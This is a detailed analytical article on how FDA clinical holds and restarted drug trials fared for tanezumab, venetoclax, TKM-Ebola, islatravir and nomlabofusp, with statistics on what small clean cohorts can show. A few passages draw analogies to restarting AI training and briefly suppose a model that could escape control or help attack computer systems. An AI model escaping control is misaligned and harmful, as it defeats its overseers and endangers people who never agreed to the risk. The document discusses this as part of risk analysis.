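Pfizer ended its old trials and designed new ones that combined most of the kinds of condition FDA uses. Because FDA had lifted the holds, these restrictions bound Pfizer through the trial protocols. The main ones for osteoarthritis patients were:

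- Nobody received more than 5 mg, injected under the skin every eight weeks. Earlier phase 3 trials had gone up to 10 mg, mostly by infusion into a vein, which gets more of the drug into the blood. The cap did not extend to back pain, where later trials still used 10 mg.
- Other painkillers had to have failed or be unsuitable, though a patient could also qualify by being unwilling to take opioids.
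- Patients could take NSAIDs for at most 10 days in each eight-week dosing interval, 30 days in six months and 60 days in a year. The limits lasted until 16 weeks after the final dose. Low-dose aspirin was exempt.
- Investigators excluded people whose X-rays showed rapidly progressive disease, dead bone, fractures, tumors, large cysts, severe misalignment or certain other bone and joint diseases. A serious injury to a knee, hip or shoulder in the past year also ruled a person out, as did some nerve disorders.
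- Every patient had X-rays of both knees, hips and shoulders before treatment and at set times afterwards. Severe joint pain that lasted two weeks despite treatment led to extra imaging.
- A central radiologist, who did not know which drug a patient was taking, read the images. If the radiologist suspected joint damage beyond the normal course of the disease, the patient stopped treatment.
- Investigators followed patients for 24 weeks after the treatment period. Most earlier trials had allowed 8.

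An independent committee of an orthopedic surgeon, a rheumatologist, a radiologist and a pathologist then classified each suspected case, also without knowing which treatment the patient had received. Three of the four had to agree. This produced a reliable count of injuries but did not directly protect participants, because the earlier reading by a radiologist was enough to stop the drug.

Other rules covered stopping a whole trial or dose group. In the longest trial, the rule applied if a tanezumab group had at least four more patients with joint events than the comparison group, at least eight more events per 1,000 patient-years and at least three times the event rate.

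### Three trials and their results

Pfizer ran three randomized, blinded osteoarthritis trials under these conditions.

| Trial | Patients treated | Treatment | Comparison | Scheduled X-rays after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1056, US and Canada | 696 | 2 doses over 16 weeks | Placebo | Week 40 |
| Study 1057, Europe and Japan | 849 | 3 doses over 24 weeks | Placebo | Weeks 24 and 48 |
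| Study 1058, worldwide | 2,996 | Up to 7 doses over 56 weeks | NSAIDs | Weeks 24, 56 and 80 |

The main safety outcome combined five diagnoses. The mildest, type 1 rapidly progressive osteoarthritis, meant that the space between the bones had narrowed by at least 2 mm in about a year. Ordinary osteoarthritis narrows it by about 0.13 mm a year on average. In type 2, bone had broken down or collapsed. The other three diagnoses were osteonecrosis and two kinds of fracture.

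| Group | Patients | Patients with a joint event | Events per 100 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies 1056 and 1057: placebo | 514 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 mg | 528 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 2.5 mg, then 5 mg | 219 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 mg | 284 | 11 | 4.6 |
| Study 1058: NSAIDs | 996 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 mg | 1,002 | 39 | 3.8 |
| 5 mg | 998 | 72 | 7.3 |

The low figure for patients who moved from 2.5 to 5 mg rests on a single event and is probably due to chance. Otherwise, joint events were more common at the higher dose. In Study 1058, there was about one extra joint event for every 43 people treated for a year with 2.5 mg of tanezumab instead of an NSAID, and about one for every 17 treated with 5 mg.

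Joint replacements in Study 1058 followed the same pattern, occurring in 26 patients on NSAIDs, 56 on 2.5 mg of tanezumab and 82 on 5 mg. Study 1056 also had more replacements on tanezumab, but Study 1057 had about the same number in every group. More than half of those in Study 1057 came from one Hungarian site that FDA could not inspect because of the pandemic.

The exclusions did not keep vulnerable people out, because FDA found no patient characteristic at the start of the trials that predicted joint events. Thirty-three events occurred in joints that had looked healthy on the first X-ray, 31 of them in people on tanezumab. In a correction to its briefing document, FDA (2021) counted three such joints with bone breakdown in Study 1058, all in patients on 5 mg.

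The drug offered a modest benefit to weigh against these injuries. Pfizer reported that pain fell by at least half in about 50% of patients on 2.5 mg, compared with 36% on placebo. In Study 1058, tanezumab relieved pain no better than the NSAIDs.

### Detecting damage and preventing it

X-rays could protect patients only if they revealed damage in time to stop the drug, and if stopping the drug then halted the damage.

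The X-ray schedule gave few chances to stop a patient's injections early. In Study 1056, the first routine X-ray after screening came 24 weeks after the treatment period ended. In Study 1057, it came at the end of treatment, after the last dose. Only the week 24 X-ray in Study 1058 could spare a patient further injections, and a patient who passed it could receive four more before the next X-ray. Inspectors also found that one American site had given some patients their week 24 injection before the central radiologist had cleared them.

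Pain was a poor substitute for X-rays because most of the joint damage caused no obvious symptoms. Of the 254 suspected injuries that the central radiologist found, 241 were on routine images and 13 were on images that doctors had ordered because of a patient's condition. Regular imaging therefore found many injuries that doctors would otherwise have missed, but often too late to act on them. Of the 49 patients on 2.5 mg with a confirmed joint event, 30 were diagnosed after they had finished or stopped treatment.

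The rule for stopping a whole dose group had a similar weakness. If it counted all confirmed joint events, the final results for 5 mg in Study 1058 far exceeded its three thresholds, and those for 2.5 mg met all but the ratio threshold. But the committee generally classified cases after it had all of a patient's images, so its count could lag well behind the joint damage.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) might have given earlier warning. In Study 1058, Pfizer collected MRI scans of many patients' hips and knees, but radiologists read most of them only if an X-ray had raised a question, or not at all. One 67-year-old woman on 5 mg had a clear X-ray at week 24. Her MRI from the same visit showed a large, unusual area of swelling in the bone marrow of her left knee, but nobody read it at the time. At week 56, an X-ray showed that bone in the knee had broken down. A single case cannot prove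 that reading the MRI at week 24 would have saved the joint.

It is also unclear whether stopping the drug helped. Pfizer argued that it did, because the committee had reviewed all the available images for 99 of 101 patients with type 1 damage and found that none had progressed to type 2. FDA replied that only 48 of the 101 had an image taken four months or more after the diagnosis, too few to assess damage that can develop slowly. Patients whose bone had already broken down did worse, and about 60% of them had a joint replaced. August Hofling, an FDA imaging specialist, warned that it "may already be too late" by the time a scan looks worrying.

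Stopping might be more dependable in a staged restart of AI training. If a capability evaluation finds that a checkpoint is dangerous, the developer can end the run and prevent the checkpoint's use, provided nobody has already released or stolen it. But timing would matter just as much, because a test at the end of a run comes too late to shorten it.

### Why FDA could not tell whether the conditions helped

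In 2019 FDA asked Pfizer to compare joint injuries in the trials run before the restart with those in the trials run after it, under the new conditions. After studying the comparison, FDA concluded that it was useless because too much else had changed between the two sets of trials.

Lower doses would have made the new trials look safer, as would the stricter definition of type 1 damage, which required a joint to have narrowed by 2 mm instead of 1 mm. More X-rays, generally longer treatment and longer follow-up would have made the trials look more dangerous. A rise or fall in the injury rate could have come from any of these changes.

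Random assignment let the trials compare tanezumab with placebo and NSAIDs, but it could not show whether monitoring helped, because everyone within a trial had the same X-ray schedule. To measure the benefit of monitoring, Pfizer would have had to monitor some patients less closely, or keep treating some whose joints were failing, which would have been hard to justify.

### Pfizer's plan and the vote of March 2021

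Pfizer applied in December 2019 to sell the 2.5 mg dose to people with moderate to severe osteoarthritis for whom other painkillers were ineffective or inappropriate. It proposed a strict safety program that would require certification for doctors, clinics and pharmacies. Patients would need X-rays of their knees and hips before treatment and every year after. They would have to avoid NSAIDs and stop treatment if they did not improve after two doses. Because a certified clinic would give every injection, it could refuse one to a patient who had missed an X-ray.

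There was a reasonable case for this plan. Pfizer pointed out that joint damage is not life-threatening, that about 3% of patients on 2.5 mg had a confirmed joint event, and that most type 1 damage did not lead to a joint replacement during the trials. Prescription opioids, an alternative treatment, were involved in 17,087 overdose deaths in the United States in 2016. In a survey that Pfizer commissioned, people with osteoarthritis were more willing to risk serious joint problems than physical dependence on opioids. A patient with no other options left might sensibly accept the drug.

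Other parts of Pfizer's argument were weaker. The company noted that the committee had attributed most joint replacements to the normal course of osteoarthritis, but that does not explain why replacements were twice as common on 2.5 mg as on NSAIDs in Study 1058, which assigned patients to treatments at random. FDA also criticized the survey for recruiting people online without a doctor's diagnosis and for saying too little about what a joint replacement involves.

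The safety program would also be less thorough than the monitoring in Study 1058, with less frequent X-rays that left out the shoulders. Ordinary radiologists would have to measure changes of a few millimeters or less on images from different clinics. Specialists had struggled to do this under much better conditions. In Study 1058, MRI did not confirm about a third of the type 1 damage cases the central radiologist had suspected on X-ray.

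FDA put the matter to a joint meeting of two advisory committees on March 24 and 25, 2021. FDA's *Questions* (2021) asked members to discuss whether the conditions in the new trials had reduced the risk, and to vote on whether Pfizer's program would ensure that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Joint Meeting of the Arthritis Advisory Committee* (2021) record 1 vote in favor and 19 against. Members were troubled that the damage was irreversible and that nobody knew how the risk would develop beyond a year of treatment. Several wanted to know what happened to injured patients after they stopped the drug. The member who voted in favor thought the program needed work but the benefits were worth the risks.

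Tanezumab never reached the US market. Pfizer and its partner, Eli Lilly, ended its development later in 2021.

### Did the conditions fail?

The members generally agreed that the conditions had not been effective, while FDA's own view was only that the data could not settle the question. Patients did continue to lose joints after the restart, but the evidence differs for each condition. Patients randomly assigned to 5 mg had about twice as many joint events as those assigned to 2.5 mg, so lower doses do less damage and the dose cap very probably saved some joints. Study 1025 gives similar support to the limits on NSAIDs. There is no comparable evidence that the X-rays protected anyone.

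In 2012 nobody knew whether a low dose of tanezumab would be safe enough, and a drug that relieved severe pain without opioids would have been worth having. This is a better argument for the restart than saying the conditions worked because they measured the harm well enough to keep the drug off the market. The new trials did reveal harms that the old ones could not, including joint damage without symptoms, injuries to healthy joints and a clear excess of joint injuries even at the lowest dose. But a permanent hold would also have kept tanezumab off the market, without injuring anyone.

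Getting the answer seriously harmed many patients. In Study 1058, 138 people on tanezumab had joint replacements, compared with about 52 if they had needed them as often as people on NSAIDs. Pfizer could have learned more from these injuries by reading the MRI scans as they came in and following the injured patients for longer.

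## 2013 to 2019: restarts limited by starting dose and by patient group

A lower dose of tanezumab reduced joint damage but did not eliminate the risk. Venetoclax, a leukemia drug from AbbVie and Genentech, restarted more successfully, largely because its worst side effect occurred within about a day of a patient's first dose or a dose increase. After two patients died, investigators lowered the starting dose and increased the dose more slowly. FDA approved the drug in 2016.

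### Tumor lysis syndrome

Chronic lymphocytic leukemia is a cancer in which abnormal white blood cells build up because they do not die when they should. Venetoclax, first known as ABT-199, blocks BCL-2, a protein that keeps these cells alive, so they destroy themselves. *Targeting BCL2 with Venetoclax in Relapsed Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* (Roberts, Davids and colleagues, 2016) reported on the first trial in people. The cancer responded in 92 of 116 patients, most of whom had already received several other treatments.

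The danger is that the drug works too fast. When a large mass of cancer cells dies within hours, their contents pour into the blood faster than the body can clear them, a condition called tumor lysis syndrome. The excess potassium can disturb the heartbeat, sometimes fatally, and the kidneys can fail.

*Tumor Lysis Syndrome in Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia with Novel Targeted Agents* (Cheson, Heitner Enschede and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two degrees of the condition, laboratory and clinical. In a laboratory case, blood tests show at least two typical changes, such as high potassium and low calcium, but the patient has no symptoms. In a clinical case, the patient also has kidney damage, an abnormal heart rhythm or a seizure, or dies.

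The trial began in June 2011 with first doses of 100 or 200 mg. All three patients in the first group had laboratory tumor lysis. The investigators then started patients on 50 or 20 mg and raised each person's dose in steps to a target of up to 1,200 mg a day.

This first correction was not enough. Of the 56 patients who entered the dose-escalation part of the trial, 3 had clinical tumor lysis syndrome and 7 had laboratory cases. One patient had kidney failure after a first dose of 50 mg and needed dialysis and 24 days in hospital. Another died suddenly on the second day after stepping up to 1,200 mg. In the third clinical case, a blood marker of kidney trouble rose but returned to normal within two days.

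### One death or two?

News reports in 2013 described two deaths, but Roberts and colleagues record only one from tumor lysis. The other patient was in a different trial, which combined venetoclax with an older drug, rituximab. Seymour, Ma and colleagues (2017) report in *Venetoclax plus rituximab in relapsed or refractory chronic lymphocytic leukaemia* that this patient died a day after a first dose of 50 mg. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2016) also lists one tumor lysis death in each trial.

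Cheson and colleagues count both deaths among the first trial's three clinical cases. This appears to be a mistake, because it replaces the patient whose kidneys recovered in two days with one who died. The correct count is one death among the 56 patients and two in the whole venetoclax program.

The second death matters for judging the first correction because it followed a starting dose of 50 mg, a quarter of the dose that had first caused concern. The case of kidney failure followed the same starting dose. The other death followed a dose increase, so a lower starting dose alone might not have prevented it.

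### Who stopped the trials in 2013

In February 2013 AbbVie suspended enrollment in five trials of venetoclax for leukemia and lymphoma. MDedge's *Company suspends enrollment in drug trials* calls the suspension voluntary. But BioSpace's *AbbVie Suspends Five Clinical Trials of Leukemia Therapy After Patient Deaths* quotes a company spokeswoman saying she expected the trials to "come off the partial clinical hold", which implies an FDA order.

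Most likely, AbbVie suspended enrollment and FDA also ordered a partial hold. AbbVie had good reason to stop enrolling at once, and a company would be unlikely to tell reporters that it was under a partial hold if it were not. FDA's role in the restart also suggests an order, since AbbVie (2013) announced in June that FDA had accepted its amended protocols and that enrollment had resumed. It is unclear which came first, and whether FDA's order covered exactly the same work as AbbVie's suspension.

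Patients already taking the drug continued, but AbbVie stopped the dose increases meant to find the highest tolerable dose. A separate study in women with lupus, an autoimmune disease, kept enrolling, which made sense because people without cancer have no tumor to break down.

The pause lasted about four months. According to The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, it gave the advantage to ibrutinib, a competing leukemia drug.

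### The new schedule

When the first trial reopened, investigators enrolled 60 more patients on a slower schedule with a target of 400 mg a day.

| Week | Daily dose | Precautions at the first dose of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 mg | Hospital stay, intravenous fluids, blood tests after 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 24 hours |
| 2 | 50 mg | The same |
| 3 | 100 mg | Outpatient visit, fluids by mouth, blood tests after 8 and 24 hours |
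| 4 | 200 mg | The same as week 3 |
| 5 onwards | 400 mg | The same as week 3 at the first 400 mg dose |

Patients also took allopurinol, which limits the production of uric acid, a waste product that can damage the kidneys. Some also received rasburicase, which breaks down uric acid already in the blood. The 21 of 60 patients who had very large lymph nodes, or moderately large ones and a high count of cancer cells in the blood, went into hospital for every dose increase.

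None of the 60 had clinical tumor lysis syndrome, and only one had a laboratory case.

The schedule suited the hazard unusually well because each step made the next one safer, as well as showing how the patient reacted. A dose of 20 mg kills some of the cancer, so less is left to break down when the patient moves to 50 mg, and less again at 100 mg. Roberts and colleagues found that the number of cancer cells in the blood fell more gradually than in the earlier patients.

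A staged restart of AI training would lack this advantage. A small training run may help a developer predict what a large one will do, but it does not make the large one less dangerous.

Blood tests also made monitoring work for venetoclax, which X-rays had not done for tanezumab. Venetoclax peaks in the blood six to eight hours after a dose, and the chemical changes show up in the tests before the patient becomes ill. Doctors can then give fluids, correct the potassium and delay the next dose. Of the 10 patients in the first cohort who had tumor lysis syndrome, 9 went back on the drug, and 8 of those had no recurrence.

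### What 60 patients without a case can prove

Sixty patients without a clinical case sounds like proof that the schedule worked. It is weaker evidence than it looks.

Suppose each patient has the same probability p of a complication. The chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians commonly look for the value of p at which that result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

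(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is a 95% upper bound on the risk.

For 60 patients, the bound is 3/60, or 5%. The rate of clinical cases in the first cohort was 3 in 56, or 5.4%. The absence of cases in 60 patients therefore only just excludes the old rate, and only if that rate is treated as exact. Three cases in 56 patients are compatible with a true risk from about 1% to 15%. If the old risk was 2%, a run of 60 patients would have had no cases 30% of the time even on the old schedule.

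Comparing the two cohorts directly accounts for the uncertainty in both. Three clinical cases occurred among the 116 patients. If the schedule had made no difference, all three would still have fallen among the first 56 patients about 11% of the time, which is too often for most researchers to accept the result as proof that the schedule mattered.

Including laboratory cases makes the evidence for the schedule much stronger. The combined rate of laboratory and clinical tumor lysis fell from 10 in 56 to 1 in 60. If the schedule had made no difference, a drop at least this large would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Laboratory tumor lysis is harmless by itself, but it is an earlier stage of the same process and more common than the clinical form, so a small trial can detect a change in it. Anyone designing a restart should look for a similar warning sign, provided there is good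 reason to think that preventing it also prevents the injury.

The size of a cohort limits what a clean result can exclude:

| Patients, none with the complication | 95% upper bound on the risk | Chance of seeing no case if the true risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Almost none |

These figures are exact because the shortcut 3/n fails for very small groups. The first row is worrying because early cancer trials often have three patients in a dose group. The design of the first venetoclax trial allowed a higher dose once at least three patients had completed three weeks at the previous one without a serious reaction. This check can detect a reaction that affects most patients, but it will usually miss one that affects 1 in 20. A trial would need about 3,000 patients without a case to lower the bound to 0.1%.

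Even a large clean cohort is evidence only about the kind of patient who entered it and the period that researchers watched. It also cannot show which condition helped, because the 60 patients had a lower starting dose, smaller dose increases, a lower final dose than some earlier patients and closer hospital care all at once. This hardly matters to a doctor who can keep all four conditions, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to drop the expensive ones.

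### Later results

The rituximab trial provided stronger evidence because it included more patients. Investigators there also cut the starting dose to 20 mg after the death, and none of the next 32 patients had clinical tumor lysis syndrome under the standard definition. One of them did need treatment for abnormal phosphate and calcium levels that fell just outside that definition.

From May 2014, AbbVie's trials matched the precautions to each patient's risk, so people with less cancer could avoid a hospital stay. The European Medicines Agency counted 122 patients treated under these rules by February 2016. Four had tumor lysis events, all serious enough to interrupt treatment, but none died or had to stop the drug permanently. AbbVie's medical review classed none of the events as clinical cases.

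The three groups together had no clinical cases among 214 patients, which gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the rate. This bound is rough because the treatments and precautions differed, but it is well below the 5.4% of the first cohort.

Results outside trials have been worse. *Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia*, a review of the side effects of newer drugs, gives an overall rate of tumor lysis syndrome of about 1.1% to 3.8% in trials with preventive measures, with no substantial clinical cases. In routine practice, the rate of clinical cases alone was 2.7% to 6%. Ordinary patients may be frailer than trial patients, and ordinary clinics may skip blood tests or hospital stays that a trial protocol would require. The safety of venetoclax depends on the precautions as well as the dose, and good results in a trial do not guarantee that people will keep taking those precautions.

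### TKM-Ebola: closed to the healthy, open to the infected

Another way to restart a trial is to change who takes the drug. FDA did this in 2014 with TKM-Ebola, an experimental treatment from the Canadian company Tekmira that was designed to stop the Ebola virus from making proteins it needs.

Tekmira was testing the drug in healthy volunteers. At higher doses, some of them released cytokines, signaling proteins that drive inflammation and can cause fever and low blood pressure. FDA put the trial on hold in July 2014, after the volunteers had taken single doses but before Tekmira began giving repeated ones. The agency wanted more data on the reaction and a safer protocol.

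By then Ebola was spreading through West Africa and killing more than half of the patients whose outcome was known. On August 7, FDA changed the full hold to a partial one. Healthy volunteers still could not receive repeated doses, but doctors could potentially give the drug to people infected with Ebola. In September FDA authorized a protocol for this treatment.

The drug was no safer in August than in July, and an infected patient might well tolerate an inflammatory reaction worse than a healthy person. But as with opakalim, the two groups faced different alternatives, because an infected patient who refused the drug would still have Ebola, while a healthy volunteer gave up no medical benefit by staying out of the trial.

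This reasoning is hard to apply to AI training. A developer could limit who uses a new model. But if the model could escape control or help someone attack computer systems, the people at risk include many who never agreed to take part and have no special need for the model.

Allowing sick patients to receive the drug did not establish whether it was safe or effective. Two patients treated in the United States survived, but they also received blood plasma from an Ebola survivor and intensive hospital care. In 2015 investigators in Sierra Leone gave 14 patients a version of the drug adapted to the outbreak strain, and 11 died. The investigators stopped the trial under a rule, set in advance, for ending it if the drug was unlikely to show a benefit. The patients had very high levels of virus in their blood and the trial had no randomized comparison group, so nobody could tell how many would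 have died without the drug, or whether it had hastened any of the deaths.

The drug's side effects would have been easier to identify in healthy volunteers, because they had no disease that could cause similar symptoms. In April 2015 FDA allowed them to take repeated doses up to a cap, an approach it used more often in later restarts.

### Venetoclax in multiple myeloma

The rule of three works for tumor lysis syndrome because these patients would rarely develop it without treatment. It is of little use for a harm that the disease also causes, such as death from infection in people with multiple myeloma, a cancer of antibody-producing cells in the bone marrow. This problem arose in venetoclax's next major trial program.

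In the phase 3 BELLINI trial, AbbVie randomly assigned 291 myeloma patients to venetoclax or a placebo, added to two standard drugs, bortezomib and dexamethasone. Venetoclax did very well by the usual measure of success, which is how long patients go before their cancer worsens or they die. Jullien, Gomez-Bougie and colleagues report in *Restoring Apoptosis with BH3 Mimetics in Mature B-Cell Malignancies* (2020) that this was typically 22.9 months on venetoclax, compared with 11.4 months on placebo.

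But more of the patients on venetoclax were dying. When FDA warned doctors about the trial in March 2019, 41 of the 194 patients on venetoclax had died (21%), compared with 11 of the 97 on placebo (11%). Infections accounted for most of the excess deaths during treatment.

Without a placebo group, investigators could easily have attributed the 41 deaths to myeloma, particularly as the drug was holding back the cancer. FDA estimated that venetoclax doubled the risk of death compared with placebo, but the 95% confidence interval ran from an increase of about 4% to almost a fourfold risk. The agency did not wait for a more precise estimate before imposing a partial hold, which AbbVie (2019) announced. The hold barred new patients from every trial of venetoclax in myeloma. Patients who were benefiting could continue, and the drug stayed on the market for leukemia.

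A restart was still plausible because some myelomas depend on BCL-2 much more than others. Laboratory studies had found that venetoclax worked especially well against myeloma cells with t(11;14), a genetic change in which parts of chromosomes 11 and 14 swap places. In an earlier trial of the drug on its own, all but two of the patients who responded had this change. In BELLINI, 90% of patients with t(11;14) who took venetoclax responded. The hope was that the benefit for this group would outweigh the danger of infection.

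AbbVie had already designed a phase 3 trial for these patients, CANOVA, which compared venetoclax plus dexamethasone with pomalidomide plus dexamethasone. On June 24, 2019, about three months after the hold began, AbbVie (2019) reported that FDA had lifted it for CANOVA but not for the other venetoclax trials in myeloma. The company had agreed to new measures to reduce risk and had revised the rules for stopping the trial if success became unlikely.

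CANOVA failed to meet its main goal. In September 2023, AbbVie announced that patients on venetoclax went a median of 9.9 months before their cancer worsened or they died, compared with 5.8 months on pomalidomide. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 24% of the time if the treatments were equally good, so the trial did not show that venetoclax was better. FDA has not approved venetoclax for myeloma, and the drug's 2026 label still warns of increased mortality in myeloma patients who take it with bortezomib and dexamethasone.

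The restart seems to have avoided the extra deaths seen in BELLINI. Median survival in CANOVA was 32.4 months on venetoclax and 24.5 months on pomalidomide, a difference that could be due to chance but does not suggest extra deaths on venetoclax. The restriction to t(11;14), the new precautions or the absence of bortezomib may explain this, but CANOVA changed all three together, so its results cannot separate their effects.

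## 2021 to 2026: restarts with a cap on dose or enrollment

AbbVie changed several things at once when it restarted venetoclax, so nobody could tell which change had helped. Three later restarts each relied mainly on one limit. Merck restarted islatravir, an HIV drug, at a third of its old daily dose, and FDA approved it in April 2026. Larimar Therapeutics had to show FDA the results of a low dose of nomlabofusp, a drug for an inherited nerve disease, before raising the dose. Many patients later had severe allergic reactions, of which there had been little sign in those results. Avidity Biosciences continued treating its existing patients with del-desiran, a drug for a muscle disease, while FDA barred new patients from enrolling.

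### Islatravir and the fall in lymphocytes

Islatravir stops HIV from copying its genetic material, and its active form stays in cells for weeks. Merck was testing it as a daily tablet with doravirine, an approved HIV drug, and as a weekly treatment. The company also hoped that a monthly pill or a yearly implant would prevent infection in healthy people.

In November 2021 Merck (2021) announced that, on the advice of the data monitoring committee, it had stopped a trial of weekly islatravir combined with MK-8507, another experimental drug. Patients were losing lymphocytes, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response, including the CD4 T cells that HIV itself destroys. According to aidsmap (2022), an HIV news service, some patients lost half their CD4 cells, and some patients' counts fell below the level that defines AIDS.

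Lymphocyte counts fell most in patients on the highest doses of MK-8507, which made that drug an obvious possible cause. But Merck then reviewed its other islatravir trials and found falls in people who had never taken MK-8507. The best evidence came from a trial in 242 healthy adults, which *Safety, Tolerability, and Pharmacokinetics of Once-Monthly Oral Islatravir* (Hillier, Bekker and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. Participants took a monthly dose of 60 mg, 120 mg or a placebo for six months. By week 24, average lymphocyte counts had fallen by 21.3% on 60 mg and 35.6% on 120 mg, and had risen by 4.4% on placebo.

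The schedules are easier to compare by the total amount a person takes in 28 days:

| Schedule | Islatravir in 28 days | Effect on blood counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mg daily | 7 mg | No fall linked to the drug |
| 2 mg weekly | 8 mg | No fall linked to the drug |
| 0.75 mg daily | 21 mg | Small average fall in CD4 cells |
| 60 mg monthly | 60 mg | Lymphocytes down 21.3% |
| 20 mg weekly, with MK-8507 | 80 mg | Some patients lost half their CD4 cells |
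| 120 mg monthly | 120 mg | Lymphocytes down 35.6% |

The harm also grew with time. *Safety and Tolerability of Oral Islatravir Once Monthly as Pre-exposure Prophylaxis*, a report on one of Merck's phase 3 prevention trials, gives an average fall of 7.4% after three months and 17.4% after nine. The first figure comes from 200 people and the second from only 53, so some of the difference may reflect which participants were still being measured. But a growing effect is plausible, because Hillier and colleagues found that the level of the drug's active form took more than two and a half weeks to fall by half, so each monthly dose added to what remained of the last one.

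Counts recovered after people stopped the drug, though not always fully. In the phase 3 trial, the average count was only 1.5% below its starting point at month 12 of the follow-up phase. In the earlier trial, Merck was still testing the blood of a few participants 48 weeks after their last dose. Their counts were 9.7% below the starting point for those who had taken 60 mg and 21.5% below for those who had taken 120 mg.

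Nobody had shown that the falls in lymphocyte counts made people ill. Infections were no more common on islatravir than on placebo, and in the trial of healthy adults, 95% of those who took it still had normal counts at week 24. But follow-up lasted less than a year, which may be too short to reveal a weakened immune system. As with the laboratory cases of tumor lysis, blood tests showed a possible problem before patients were obviously harmed.

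Merck could have missed the warning for longer. Its animal studies had shown no loss of T cells, and the trial of healthy adults did not originally count CD4 cells separately. Merck added that test in December 2021, after the other trials had shown a problem. The cause is still uncertain. *Oral Islatravir in Macaques Decreases Lymphocytes and Monocytes* (2026) reports a similar effect in monkeys and suggests that the drug's active form builds up in cells and stops them from multiplying.

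### A full hold for prevention and a partial hold for treatment

On December 6, 2021, Merck paused enrollment in its two phase 3 prevention trials, again on the advice of a data monitoring committee, but planned to keep giving the monthly pill to people already enrolled (Merck, 2021). A week later, FDA overrode the plan to continue dosing. It placed full holds on six studies, covering the monthly pill, the implant and an injectable form, and partial holds on seven studies of the daily tablet (Merck, 2021).

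Healthy volunteers in the prevention trials had to stop islatravir, and Merck offered them an approved daily pill instead. HIV patients who had started the daily tablet could stay on it at the old dose, but Merck could not enroll anyone new.

The case for letting patients continue the daily tablet rested mainly on the small size of the fall in CD4 cells it had caused. HIV soon starts multiplying again in patients who stop treatment altogether, but most of these patients could have switched to other drugs. In another trial, which tested a weekly combination of islatravir and lenacapavir, Merck and its partner Gilead stopped all dosing and put participants back on their previous treatment.

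### The restart at 0.25 mg

In September 2022 Merck announced new phase 3 trials of the daily tablet with less islatravir. The new dose was 0.25 mg, down from 0.75 mg, but Merck's announcement gave only the old dose, and some press reports gave the wrong figure. FDA had agreed to the plan but kept a partial hold on any study using more than the new dose. The weekly combination with lenacapavir also resumed, at 2 mg of islatravir.

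Merck already had good reason to think that 0.25 mg would work, because an earlier trial had compared daily doses of 0.25, 0.75 and 2.25 mg. According to aidsmap, 86% of previously untreated patients on the lowest dose had reached an undetectable level of virus, compared with 90% on 0.75 mg. Correll, Molina and colleagues (2022) later examined blood counts at all three doses in *Total lymphocyte and CD4+ T‐cell count changes in participants receiving islatravir*. Merck's mathematical model relating the amount of drug in the body to blood counts also predicted no fall in those counts at 0.25 mg.

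The phase 3 results supported the prediction. In *Modeling Confirms Islatravir 0.25 mg Administered Daily Has No Adverse Effect*, Maas, Poland and colleagues (2026) updated the model with data from patients whose HIV was already under control and reached the same conclusion. They all work for Merck or research contractors, but the trials had comparison groups, so the conclusion does not depend on the model alone.

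The lower dose also controlled the virus. In two trials, about 1.5% of patients who switched to the new tablet had detectable HIV after 48 weeks, compared with 0.6% of patients on a standard three-drug pill in one trial and 4.9% of those who stayed on their previous drugs in the other. A third trial, in people new to treatment, also met its main goal. FDA approved the tablet in April 2026.

### The cost of the islatravir cap

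Merck dropped the monthly prevention pill when it announced the restart. A monthly pill has to leave enough drug in the body to last until the next dose, and Merck had set a target concentration for this. Four weeks after a first dose of 60 mg, 2 of the 36 people tested were below the target. A month of the new daily tablets contains about 7 mg of islatravir in total, and a monthly pill with that dose would probably have left many more people unprotected.

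Side effects are also less acceptable in a drug used for prevention, because the people taking it are healthy and there are many of them. Merck turned to a related drug, MK-8527, hoping for long-lasting protection without the damage to blood cells.

The restart therefore saved the less original part of the program. HIV patients already had several good daily treatments, as aidsmap pointed out, while a monthly prevention pill would have been new. About 1.5 million people caught HIV in 2022, and many people at risk find it hard to take a pill every day. Still, the decision is hard to fault, because a third of the old dose was enough to treat HIV, but Merck had no evidence that any monthly dose could prevent it without lowering lymphocyte counts.

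### Nomlabofusp: 25 mg first, then a review

People with Friedreich's ataxia make too little frataxin, a protein that the energy-producing parts of their cells need. They gradually lose their balance, clear speech and the ability to walk. Nomlabofusp, which Larimar first called CTI-1601, is an injection designed to deliver frataxin.

In May 2021 FDA put Larimar's program on full hold because monkeys had died in a 26-week study. Larimar had no patients in a trial at the time, so nobody lost treatment. But Global Genes' *Larimar Says $95 Million Placement Cancelled After FDA Places Clinical Hold* (2021) reported that the company's $95 million sale of shares to private investors had fallen through.

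Larimar sent FDA the full monkey study in a complete response. In February 2022 the company announced that FDA was continuing the hold and wanted more data (Larimar Therapeutics, 2022). Larimar then asked for a meeting. The two sides discussed how to end the hold "in full or in part", and Larimar proposed a short study of different doses before any long-term treatment (Larimar Therapeutics, 2022).

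Of the 34 monkeys, 3 had died, all in the two highest dose groups. On September 14, 2022, Larimar Therapeutics (2022) announced that FDA had replaced the full hold with a partial one. FDA accepted Larimar's proposed design with one addition. The first group of patients could take 25 mg, but nobody could take 50 mg until FDA had reviewed the first group's data and agreed. The trial's own data monitoring committee also had to review the data.

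The main gap in the human data was duration. Patients in Larimar's phase 1 trials had taken up to 100 mg a day without a serious adverse event, which makes the cap look strict, but no one had taken the drug for more than 13 days, and patients on 25 mg had taken it for only 4. The new trial narrowed the gap a little by giving patients an injection every day for two weeks and then every other day until day 28. Four weeks is still less than a sixth of the length of the monkey study.

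FDA cleared the 50 mg group in July 2023, about ten months after the restart. In May 2024, Larimar Therapeutics (2024) announced that FDA had reviewed both groups and removed the partial hold. The two steps, each with four weeks of dosing, took 20 months in total. The rest of that time went to recruitment, analysis and review.

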